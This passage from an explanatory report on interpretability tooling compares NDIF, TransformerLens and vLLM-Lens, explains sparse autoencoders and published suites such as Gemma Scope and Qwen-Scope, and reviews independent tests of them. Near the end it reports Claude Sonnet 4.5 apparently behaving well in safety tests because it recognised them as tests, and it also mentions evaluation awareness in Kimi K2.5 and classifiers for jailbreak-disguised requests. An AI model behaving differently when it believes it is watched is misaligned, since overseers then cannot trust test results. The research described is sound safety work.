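Many universities have a shared computing cluster, where researchers reserve a machine and load a model onto it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared this with NDIF by swapping activations between prompts in a batch of 32 examples from the "John and Mary" task. The cluster machine had four H100 processors, which were among the best available in 2024. The table gives some of their times in seconds for Meta's OPT and Llama models, and a break-even point calculated from those times.

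| Model | Cluster: loading | Cluster: one batch | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: one batch | Break-even (batches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 8 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 | 114 |

The team concludes that NDIF saves time for models with about 3 billion weights or more. That is true of a single batch, but only because NDIF has loaded the model in advance. The experiment itself took longer on NDIF at every size, mostly because of the communication between the researcher's computer and the server. If loading takes L seconds and each batch takes r, a researcher who runs n batches in one sitting spends L + nr. The two options take equally long when

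n = (L on the cluster − set-up on NDIF) / (r on NDIF − r on the cluster).

By this calculation, the cluster becomes faster than NDIF after about 114 batches for Llama 3.1 70B. The number is uncertain because NDIF's times varied by a tenth of a second or more. Bundling runs into one request would also help NDIF. Still, the comparison suggests that a group with its own H100s has little reason to use NDIF for a long series of experiments on a model that fits on them. The service is most useful to groups without such hardware, which would otherwise not do the experiments.

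Petals, an earlier project, instead splits a large model among volunteers, who each host a few layers on their own machines. A prompt's activations travel from one machine to the next. To change the activations at some layer, a researcher has to receive them over the internet, edit them on their own computer and send them back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed private versions of Petals and NDIF on one server and connected to it at about 60 megabytes a second. The two were about equally fast at running the model without interventions, but NDIF was much faster when the researchers intervened. This was because NDIF edited the activations and computed the difference between the two names' scores on the server, then sent back only that difference.

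### TransformerLens and tools for the largest models

TransformerLens, the best-known alternative to NNsight, runs on the researcher's own hardware. Neel Nanda wrote the first version in 2022, after he had left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, because the public tools were poor. Early versions converted every model they supported into one common form, so a researcher could write an analysis once and apply it to several model families. For example, the attention heads in layer 4 had the same name and layout in GPT-2 as in Pythia.

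The common form made small models pleasant to study, but adding new models was slow. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, the developers had to map every design into their single implementation, and the notes for version 3.0 call this the project's biggest difficulty. Conversion also adds to loading time. In the 2024 tests, TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and NNsight took 6.0, although the two were equally fast at swapping activations in that model.

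Version 3 instead wraps the code that Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, provides for each model. According to the project's TransformerLens introduction, this covers more than 9,000 models in over 50 design families. The lead developer was also working on a tool that would use Anthropic's Claude to draft the code for each new family, so this independent library may come to rely on a company's closed model to add support for new open models.

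TransformerLens is the natural choice for detailed work on individual heads and circuits in a model that fits on the researcher's own machine. NNsight is better for unusual architectures, since it accepts any PyTorch network, including image generators, and for researchers who want to develop a method on a small model and then run the same code on a much larger one. The difference between them has narrowed, because TransformerLens now supports far more architectures and NDIF's tools include NNterp, which, like TransformerLens, standardises common techniques across model families.

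Both are slow when a researcher only needs simple measurements on many prompts. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) presents a tool, published by the UK government, that adds interpretability functions to vLLM, a program for running models quickly. Its developers generated 1,000 answers with OPT 30B and saved the activations from one layer. Their tool was 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight that also uses vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. They ran the test on the computer they had tuned their tool for, and note that an unreleased version of NNsight matched it on one processor and took 1.9 times as long on four. The tool can also do much less, because it reads and changes only the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. Without modification, it can't be used to study what a single attention head does.

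### Public money, and who can use the service

NDIF depends on US government funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for the project. HigherGov's record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, dates it from May 2024 to April 2028 and shows that NSF had committed $6.19 million by August 2025. TransformerLens has had much less funding. The budget in Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding*, an appeal for donations, includes $10,000 for the library's maintainer.

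The grant pays for people as well as research, but the team is small for a national service. NDIF's staff page lists three software engineers. The processors belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says NDIF also draws on the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme with 28 private-sector contributors. It isn't clear whether NDIF receives any of their contributions.

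In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed four models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready, while Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 were "warm". In September 2025, NDIF (2025) recruited users for a pilot that let them load other models from Hugging Face on demand. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* now lists on-demand loading, including of checkpoints, as part of the service. A group could request an intermediate version of a large OLMo model and study its training without owning the hardware. People who don't write code can use Workbench, a website that NDIF (2025) opened to the public in October 2025. They can also look up a model's features on the website Neuronpedia.

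Anyone can install NNsight, but NDIF's free, publicly funded processors are only for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. An independent researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo needs a US partner or their own machine. NDIF hosts only open-weight models, though Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could offer the same kind of access to a closed model while keeping its weights secret.

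NDIF reports more than 110 published papers that used its tools, and users at over 100 universities and laboratories. The papers include those that used only the NNsight library, which works well on a laptop with GPT-2. These totals don't show how many papers ran experiments on NDIF's servers, or how many studied a model too large for the researchers to run themselves. That second number would show whether the service has reduced the gap the team measured in 2024. Without it, the totals are good evidence that researchers find the software useful, but weak evidence that they have moved to larger models.

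### Queues, memory and trillion-parameter models

People who share one copy of a model have to wait for each other's requests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B at the same time, each sending a prompt of at most 24 tokens and saving the output of one random layer. The median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, and response times became less predictable, even though these were about the smallest requests anyone would make. If 50 people each sent one of the Llama 3.1 70B batches from the speed test, which take about two seconds to run, the last would wait for well over a minute and a half. That wait is tolerable for a single experiment, but a circuit search may need thousands of runs.

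Memory is the harder limit. In June 2026 NDIF had one machine with eight H200 processors and six with four older A40s each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the H200 machine has 1,128. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, and DeepSeek R1 takes up 671 at 1 byte per weight, the precision at which its developer released it. The machine can hold either model but not both, which is probably why neither was permanently loaded. Activations and any gradients a researcher requests also take up memory.

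The largest open models have since outgrown this machine. In October 2026 Hugging Face added support for Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). At 2 bytes per weight, it needs 2,000 gigabytes. At 1 byte, it would fit but leave only about 128 gigabytes for everyone's experiments and no space for another large model. Half a byte per weight would leave more room, and some developers release their weights in such compact formats. Where they don't, compressing the weights changes the model slightly, so researchers would be studying an altered version.

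Researchers with enough hardware can already work at this scale. *vLLM-Lens* reports a test of three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which also has a trillion weights. The test took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on four machines of the British supercomputer Isambard, each with four H100s. The paper also cites a 2026 study that found signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models. If other safety-relevant behaviours also appear only at this size, groups limited to a single graphics card cannot study them directly, even though anyone can download the weights.

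## Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope: published sparse autoencoders

NDIF can send a researcher the activations of a large model, but these are thousands of numbers for each word, and nobody can read them directly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one of the main tools for turning those numbers into concepts people can name. Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes more computing power than most university groups have, so Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Fudan University and others have trained large sets and put them online.

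### Why single neurons are hard to read

A researcher trying to understand a model might start with a single neuron, collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. Often they have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website).

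The leading explanation is superposition. A layer with 512 neurons has only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the model may need to represent many thousands of concepts. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap. Overlapping concepts interfere only when they occur together, and most of them rarely do. But the overlap makes individual neurons hard for researchers to interpret, because each one helps represent many concepts.

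Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent neurons from having mixed meanings by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once. The neurons had mixed meanings even when only one could be active at a time. Suppose, for example, that a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but can only narrow the next word to three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model can always narrow the next word to two options, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. The team therefore left the model as it was and looked for the features afterwards.

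### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. It takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder produces f, a list of M feature strengths, where M is usually many times larger than n. The function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. In the version that researchers used in 2023, training adjusts the weights to minimise

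L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The squared term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The sum penalises it for using features, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild everything by mixing hundreds of features, and none of them would need to mean anything. The concepts are not specified in advance. People or other language models label the features later by reading the text on which each one is active.

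In a small example with two neurons and three features, the direction of "French" is (1, 0), that of "law" is (0, 1), and that of "apostrophe" is (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to French and apostrophes, and the second to law and apostrophes, so neither has a single meaning. If the apostrophe feature has strength 3 at some word and the other features are absent, the activation is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4).

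Suppose that the SAE has already learned the three directions, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has biases of zero. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction:

French: 1.8 × 1 + 2.4 × 0 = 1.8

law: 1.8 × 0 + 2.4 × 1 = 2.4

apostrophe: 1.8 × 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8 = 3.0

Early SAEs used ReLU for σ, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. All three features therefore stay active, and the decoder adds them up to (3.6, 4.8), twice the true activation, with a squared error of 9. An encoder bias of −2.4 would set French and law to zero, but it would also cut the apostrophe's strength from 3 to 0.6. The sparsity penalty also reduces feature strengths, though less severely. If λ is 1 and only the apostrophe feature is active, with strength f, the loss is (3 − f)² + f. This is lowest at f = 2.5, so the SAE learns to understate the feature.

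Two newer designs separate the choice of which features are active from the estimate of how strong they are. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With K = 1, the example gives (0, 0, 3) and a perfect reconstruction. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a threshold, leaves strengths above it unchanged, and sets those below it to zero. In the example, a threshold of 2.5 for all three features gives the same result. The JumpReLU loss replaces the sum of strengths with λ times the number of active features (λ‖f‖₀), so shrinking a feature from 3 to 2.5 no longer reduces the penalty. JumpReLU can also use more features for some words than for others, whereas TopK keeps the same number for every word.

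All these designs assume that the explanation with the fewest features is the right one. In the example, French at strength 1.8 together with law at 2.4 would produce the same activation, (1.8, 2.4), as the apostrophe feature alone. The SAE would output the apostrophe because that takes only one feature, and it would be wrong if the word came from a French legal text. Such coincidences should be less common with thousands of neurons.

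### An outside group and Anthropic in 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September 2023, before Anthropic published its own paper on the method on 4 October, which acknowledged theirs. They worked at EleutherAI, the Bristol AI Safety Centre, the non-profit Apollo Research and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

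Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the 70-million and 410-million Pythia models. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from sample passages and then had a language model use the description to predict where else the feature would be active. In the early layers, the features scored far better than individual neurons and several standard alternatives, but the advantage shrank deeper in the model and almost disappeared in the last layer. Scores also varied between features, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one dictionary, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. One of the clearest features was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the activations mainly made "s" less likely as the next token, as expected if the model uses the feature to finish words like "let's".

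Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a simpler model, with one layer and 512 neurons, but in much more depth. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096. They found that training on more data made the features sharper. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million activations for the SAEs in one of their main experiments.

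The outside group was first with the result, but the idea it tested owed a good deal to Anthropic, which had made the case for superposition in a 2022 study of toy networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) uses the path from that study to SAEs as its model of how theoretical work can have an impact. By 2024 Hoagy Cunningham, the outside paper's first author, had joined Anthropic and co-authored its study of SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet.

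### The published suites

SAEs soon looked too expensive for large models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warned that they could be orders of magnitude larger than the models they explain. Alibaba's released SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B have 81,920 features for each of 64 layers. Each feature needs 5,120 weights in the encoder and as many in the decoder, so one full set has about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model.

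The table compares the main releases. A "dictionary" here means one trained SAE or transcoder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it approximates what a layer computes.

| Release | Base models | Layers | Dictionaries | Features in each | Stated training cost | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | All; three in 27B | Over 400, or over 2,000 with sparsity variants | 16,000 to 1 million | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute | CC BY 4.0 |
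| Llama Scope (Fudan University, 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | 256 | 33,000 or 131,000 | One A100 is enough to train an SAE | None given in the paper |
| EleutherAI's SAEs | Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B | Varies by set | Varies by set | 131,000 or 262,000 | None | MIT for the smaller 3.1 set |
| Goodfire's SAEs (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | One in each | 2 | Not given | None | None given in the announcement |
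| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | All | No total given | 16,000 to 1 million | About 110 petabytes of stored data | CC BY 4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba, 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 544, in 14 groups | 33,000 to 131,000 | None | Alibaba's own |

Google DeepMind's suites are the most complete. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes JumpReLU SAEs for three places in every layer of the two smaller models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It has more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers a newer model family, with versions for both the base and the assistant model at each size. It also adds transcoders for every layer, which researchers use to trace how features in one layer affect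 those in the next. The figure of 110 petabytes comes from Endigest, an automatic summary of DeepMind's blog post, which also mentions more than a trillion trained weights.

Fudan University's suite, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), shows that a university can do this too. It contains 256 TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, in two sizes at each of four places in every layer. A quarter of them are transcoders. The researchers had GPT-4o grade a sample of the features, checked some by hand, and could not interpret about 10%. They also tested whether dictionaries trained on the base model work on Meta's assistant version. In layer 15, replacing the activations with the larger SAE's reconstruction raised the language model's loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the assistant. The two figures come from different kinds of text, so they don't show that the SAE suits the assistant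 better, but one suite can evidently serve both models in nearly every layer.

EleutherAI released less polished sets. At one point, its page for Llama 3 8B offered one finished SAE, for layer 24, and early checkpoints for the other layers, whose SAEs were still being trained. Its later *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* uses a version of TopK that lets researchers choose the number of active features after training. Each dictionary in that set has 262,000 features, according to Neuronpedia's *29-ELEUTHER_GP-RES-262K* page. EleutherAI released the 131,000-feature set under the MIT licence.

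Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, covered the largest model in the table, Llama 3.3 70B, but only one layer of it. It made the SAE available through a paid product's API in December 2024 (Goodfire, 2024) and released the weights on 10 January 2025. According to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the same SAEs power that product. A single layer is enough to detect a concept or steer the model towards it, but not to follow a computation from layer to layer.

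The suites also differ in whether outsiders could reproduce them. Google and Alibaba trained theirs on private text, so an outside group can use the dictionaries but can't repeat the training exactly. Fudan used SlimPajama and EleutherAI used RedPajama, both public collections, and Goodfire used a public set of a million chatbot conversations. Google's private text has the advantage of coming from the same distribution as the text that trained the first Gemma models (for Gemma Scope) and Gemma 3 (for Gemma Scope 2), whereas nobody outside Meta can say how closely SlimPajama resembles Llama's training data.

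### What a suite saves a university group

The high cost of SAEs limits research outside industry, as Lieberum and colleagues point out, and their own figures allow a rough estimate of it. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3. Gemma Scope took over 20% of that, or at least 6.2 × 10²². An Nvidia A100, a processor found in many university labs, can do up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and reaching half that rate in practice is good going. The whole suite would therefore take

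6.2 × 10²² / 1.56 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 12 and a half years on one A100, and 19 months on a machine with eight. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each processor, the bill would be about $220,000, before storage.

Storage is also a serious problem. A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activations at one place in Llama 3.1 8B take up about 8,000, according to He and colleagues. Lieberum and colleagues saved activations to disk so that they could train several SAEs on them. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project used about 20 pebibytes. The disks also had to be fast, because training a single SAE required reading more than a gibibyte a second.

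However, few groups need a whole suite. DeepMind's system processed 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds when it trained a dictionary of 131,000 features on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion activations take

(8 × 10⁹ / 4,096) × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds,

which is about a day, not counting the time to produce the activations. He and colleagues also found a way around the storage. Their system runs the language model and trains the SAE in turns, keeping only a small, shuffled buffer of activations, so one A100 can train an SAE on an 8-billion-weight model. The drawback is that a group that wants dictionaries of two sizes has to run the language model twice.

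The time a group saves depends on its project. Someone who wants to find a feature for refusals in one layer could train a dictionary without much help, so a published one saves perhaps a week or two. Someone who wants to follow a refusal through all of Gemma 2 9B needs dictionaries for three places in each of 42 layers. At a day each, training those 126 dictionaries would occupy the same eight chips for over four months, and that covers only one dictionary size and one level of sparsity. Most university groups would not attempt such a project without a published suite.

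### Unwanted language switches in Qwen

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Alibaba's dictionaries as tools for improving models as well as studying them. The team uses them to choose test questions, detect toxic text, create training examples and correct faults. One fault is that a model occasionally slips into another language, for example by putting Chinese words in an English answer. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't correct this well, because it shows the model good answers without marking the switch as a mistake.

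The team first looked for features specific to a language. For Chinese, they took each feature's average strength on Chinese text, subtracted its average on other languages, and kept the features with the largest difference. In answers that switched to Chinese, the Chinese feature grew stronger over the preceding words and peaked at the switch. To test whether the feature helped cause the switch, they subtracted its direction from the activations just before that point. The model then switched less often, while subtracting the feature for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

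They then added this finding to the training objective:

L = L_prediction + λ × average of Σ max(0, fₛ(x) − α).

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next word. The sum is over the Chinese features, and the average is over text in other languages. fₛ(x) is the feature's strength before σ is applied, and α is its normal level in the language concerned. The penalty therefore applies only when a Chinese feature rises above its normal level in text that isn't Chinese. After training, the model works without the SAE.

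The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the unwanted language after training on 210,000 examples. Two columns show results for rival methods, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) and fine-tuning with a different penalty.

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With GRPO | With a different penalty | With SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
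| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The SAE method did best in every comparison, but its margins varied widely. It cut switches to Chinese by almost three quarters in the small model but by less than a third in the larger one, where it beat the rival methods by only 4 answers in 10,000. Deng and colleagues conclude that the method preserves the models' other abilities, which is mostly fair. When the larger model was trained on 110,000 examples to avoid Chinese, its score rose from 95.9 to 98.3 on a programming test, but fell from 52.2 to 50.1 on MMLU and from 42.5 to 39.6 on a test of common sense. The rival methods had side effects of a similar size, and one of them lowered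 the common-sense score by 8 points.

An outside group could now repeat most of this work with the published dictionaries. The problem is a rare defect that annoys customers, which is also the kind a company would choose to work on.

### Subsidy and influence

Google and Alibaba are giving away sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that most universities couldn't produce, and on one view this is simply support for independent science. Google's terms fit that view. Anyone can use its SAEs, even commercially, as long as they give credit, and Google has no say in what they publish. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demo on Neuronpedia is free and runs in a browser. McDougall and colleagues also suggest research that could expose weaknesses in their own method, such as comparing SAEs with simpler techniques on practical tasks and looking for features that SAEs can't represent.

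The other view is that the companies are deciding what outsiders study, and the strongest evidence for this is the choice of model. Google trained dictionaries only for Gemma, and Alibaba's suite covers only Qwen. Because a dictionary works only on the model it was trained for, or a close relative, anyone who needs dictionaries for every layer has a strong reason to pick one of these families. The companies' choice also affects people early in their careers. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that ARENA, a course that trains AI safety researchers, will switch its teaching material from the first Gemma Scope to the second. Neither company chose a fully open model, so researchers who pick a model for its dictionaries give up the training data and checkpoints that Pythia and OLMo offer.

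The companies' influence on methods is less clear. Outside researchers were training SAEs before any company released a suite, but the designs they now use come largely from companies. OpenAI introduced TopK SAEs, which Fudan and EleutherAI adapted, and DeepMind developed the JumpReLU version. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after it had "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools like SAEs, and McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE designs than about using SAEs to debug strange behaviour or study large circuits. Outside groups risk spending years on SAEs because good free tools exist for them, after the company that made the tools has moved on. Whether SAEs deserve that effort depends on how they perform in independent tests.

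Alibaba's terms give it more direct control. A copy of Qwen's model card lists the company's own licence instead of a standard one. The card prohibits using interpretability tools to "interfere with model capabilities" for purposes other than scientific research, or to generate harmful information that violates "socialist core values". Deng and colleagues add that violators automatically lose their authorisation, and that the project owner has the final say on what the statement means. A university study of how Qwen refuses political questions would probably count as scientific research. But a researcher who used the dictionaries to switch off those refusals and published the answers would depend on how Alibaba interpreted the terms.

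Nobody seems to have published a count of the outside papers that use each suite, which would help to settle how much influence the companies have. Downloads are a poor substitute, since Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page doesn't track them and EleutherAI's page for its 262,000-feature set once showed only eight in a month. McDougall and colleagues write that the research based on the first Gemma Scope encouraged them, but they don't give a number. Readers can check how easy the suites are to use. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page lists Alibaba's dictionaries for loading through SAELens, a popular software library. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page can browse the features but can't yet test them on their own text.

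Some outside researchers train their own SAEs. For *REINS SAE*, a 2026 conference paper on making models refuse harmful requests, Ding, Xu and colleagues trained SAEs for a Qwen model and released them under the Apache 2.0 licence. Outsiders can afford to do this for a few layers, which limits how far a company can steer that kind of research.

Independently trained SAEs fall further short in quality when they cover a whole model. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8-27B, also under Apache 2.0 according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, but Qwen-Scope stops at Qwen3.5. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an independently trained set on Hugging Face, provides an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers. Each was trained on 110 million tokens, all from programming, whereas Google trained each SAE in the first Gemma Scope on 4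 to 16 billion tokens of general text. The set may well serve its purpose of helping to speed up the model's code generation, but someone studying how the model handles law or medicine would still have to wait for Alibaba to release SAEs or find the computing power to train their own.

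## Independent tests of sparse autoencoders

Outside researchers have used published SAEs both to build on the method and to test whether it works. Testing is hard because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so an SAE's features can't be checked directly. Most early work relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations or how well a short description predicts when a feature is active.

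Since 2024, researchers have run more demanding tests. Some apply SAEs to practical tasks and compare them with methods that need less compute. Others alter the experiment and check whether the results change or stay the same as they should. For example, an SAE should find roughly the same features when its training starts from different random values, and it should not find convincing features in an untrained language model.

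### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from a group mostly at Stanford, covers detection and steering. Detection means recognising from a model's activations whether a text involves a given concept, and steering means changing the activations so that the model brings the concept into its answers. The group tested the assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, using SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each layer they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the SAE's own features, so every concept should have had a matching feature.

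They also gave the rival methods 144 labelled examples of each concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. The simplest rival was difference in means, which subtracts one average activation from another:

w = (average over texts with the concept) − (average over texts without it).

A researcher detects the concept in an activation h by multiplying h by w, and steers the model by adding a multiple of w to h. The table gives the average scores over both models.

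| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the group's own method, which learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
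| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

The steering scores are lower than they look. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is 0 if any rating is 0. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most one answer in six was acceptable on all three counts. By the same reasoning, prompting succeeded at least 45% of the time.

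Inadequate feature descriptions accounted for much of the SAE's low detection score. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed under a different description. They acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Better feature selection did not improve steering, however. The detection test may also have been too easy to separate good methods from adequate ones, since counting words did about as well as the best SAE result.

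### Classifiers built from SAE features

With plenty of clean examples, a simple classifier works well without an SAE. But when examples are few or mislabelled, a classifier that uses a few meaningful SAE features might be less prone to error than one that uses thousands of raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets, with tasks that ranged from recognising front-page headlines to identifying an athlete's sport. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

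The researchers imitated a practitioner choosing among several tools. For each dataset, they tried five standard kinds of classifier, kept the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on fresh test data. They then added SAE-based classifiers to the options and repeated the process. If SAEs help, the average test score should go up. This method avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score, which a real user couldn't have known to choose.

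With ample data, an SAE classifier scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the balance between the two classes. SAEs did not meaningfully improve results at any setting. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, SAEs did no better when up to half the labels were wrong, and they did worse on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples.

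In one of those eight, the task was to recognise the phrase "living room", with English examples for training and altered ones for testing. The SAE classifier used a feature for living rooms, but also an unrelated one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model ranked most relevant raised the score by 0.024.

Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, that promising results had repeatedly misled them until they found a stronger baseline. For example, Anthropic researchers had reported that SAEs gave a small advantage in detecting biology-related misuse, because SAE features made it possible to combine evidence from the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers using this approach outperformed classifiers that read only one token, but did not consistently outperform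 a better classifier that also read the whole prompt.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a similar result about their own SAEs. They wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with two new kinds. They reasoned that a classifier built on a few SAE features would rely on harmfulness itself, while an ordinary linear classifier would rely on accidental details of the training prompts.

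The ordinary classifier did better instead, scoring about 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the classifier on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear classifier on activations reconstructed by the SAE. It scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. This doesn't show why the feature-based classifiers failed. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many things in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for it, or the model may represent it as a single concept that the SAE missed.

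SAEs did help clean the data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from harmful prompts. The team removed this and similar flaws before the final comparison, which also helped the linear classifier. This made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, although Kantamneni and colleagues had found such flaws with simpler methods.

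Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs and gave their own fundamental work on them a lower priority, though they did not call SAEs useless. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this change of priorities into a general policy. The team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks in favour of problems on which it can measure success. It calls its 2024 SAE research a tactical mistake because it had judged progress by how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstructed activations, and nobody knew how much accuracy would be enough.

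*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk Nanda (2025) gave that month, illustrated the new approach with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, misbehaviour returned in about 8% of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

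One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected to the policy, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it.

### Different random seeds, different features

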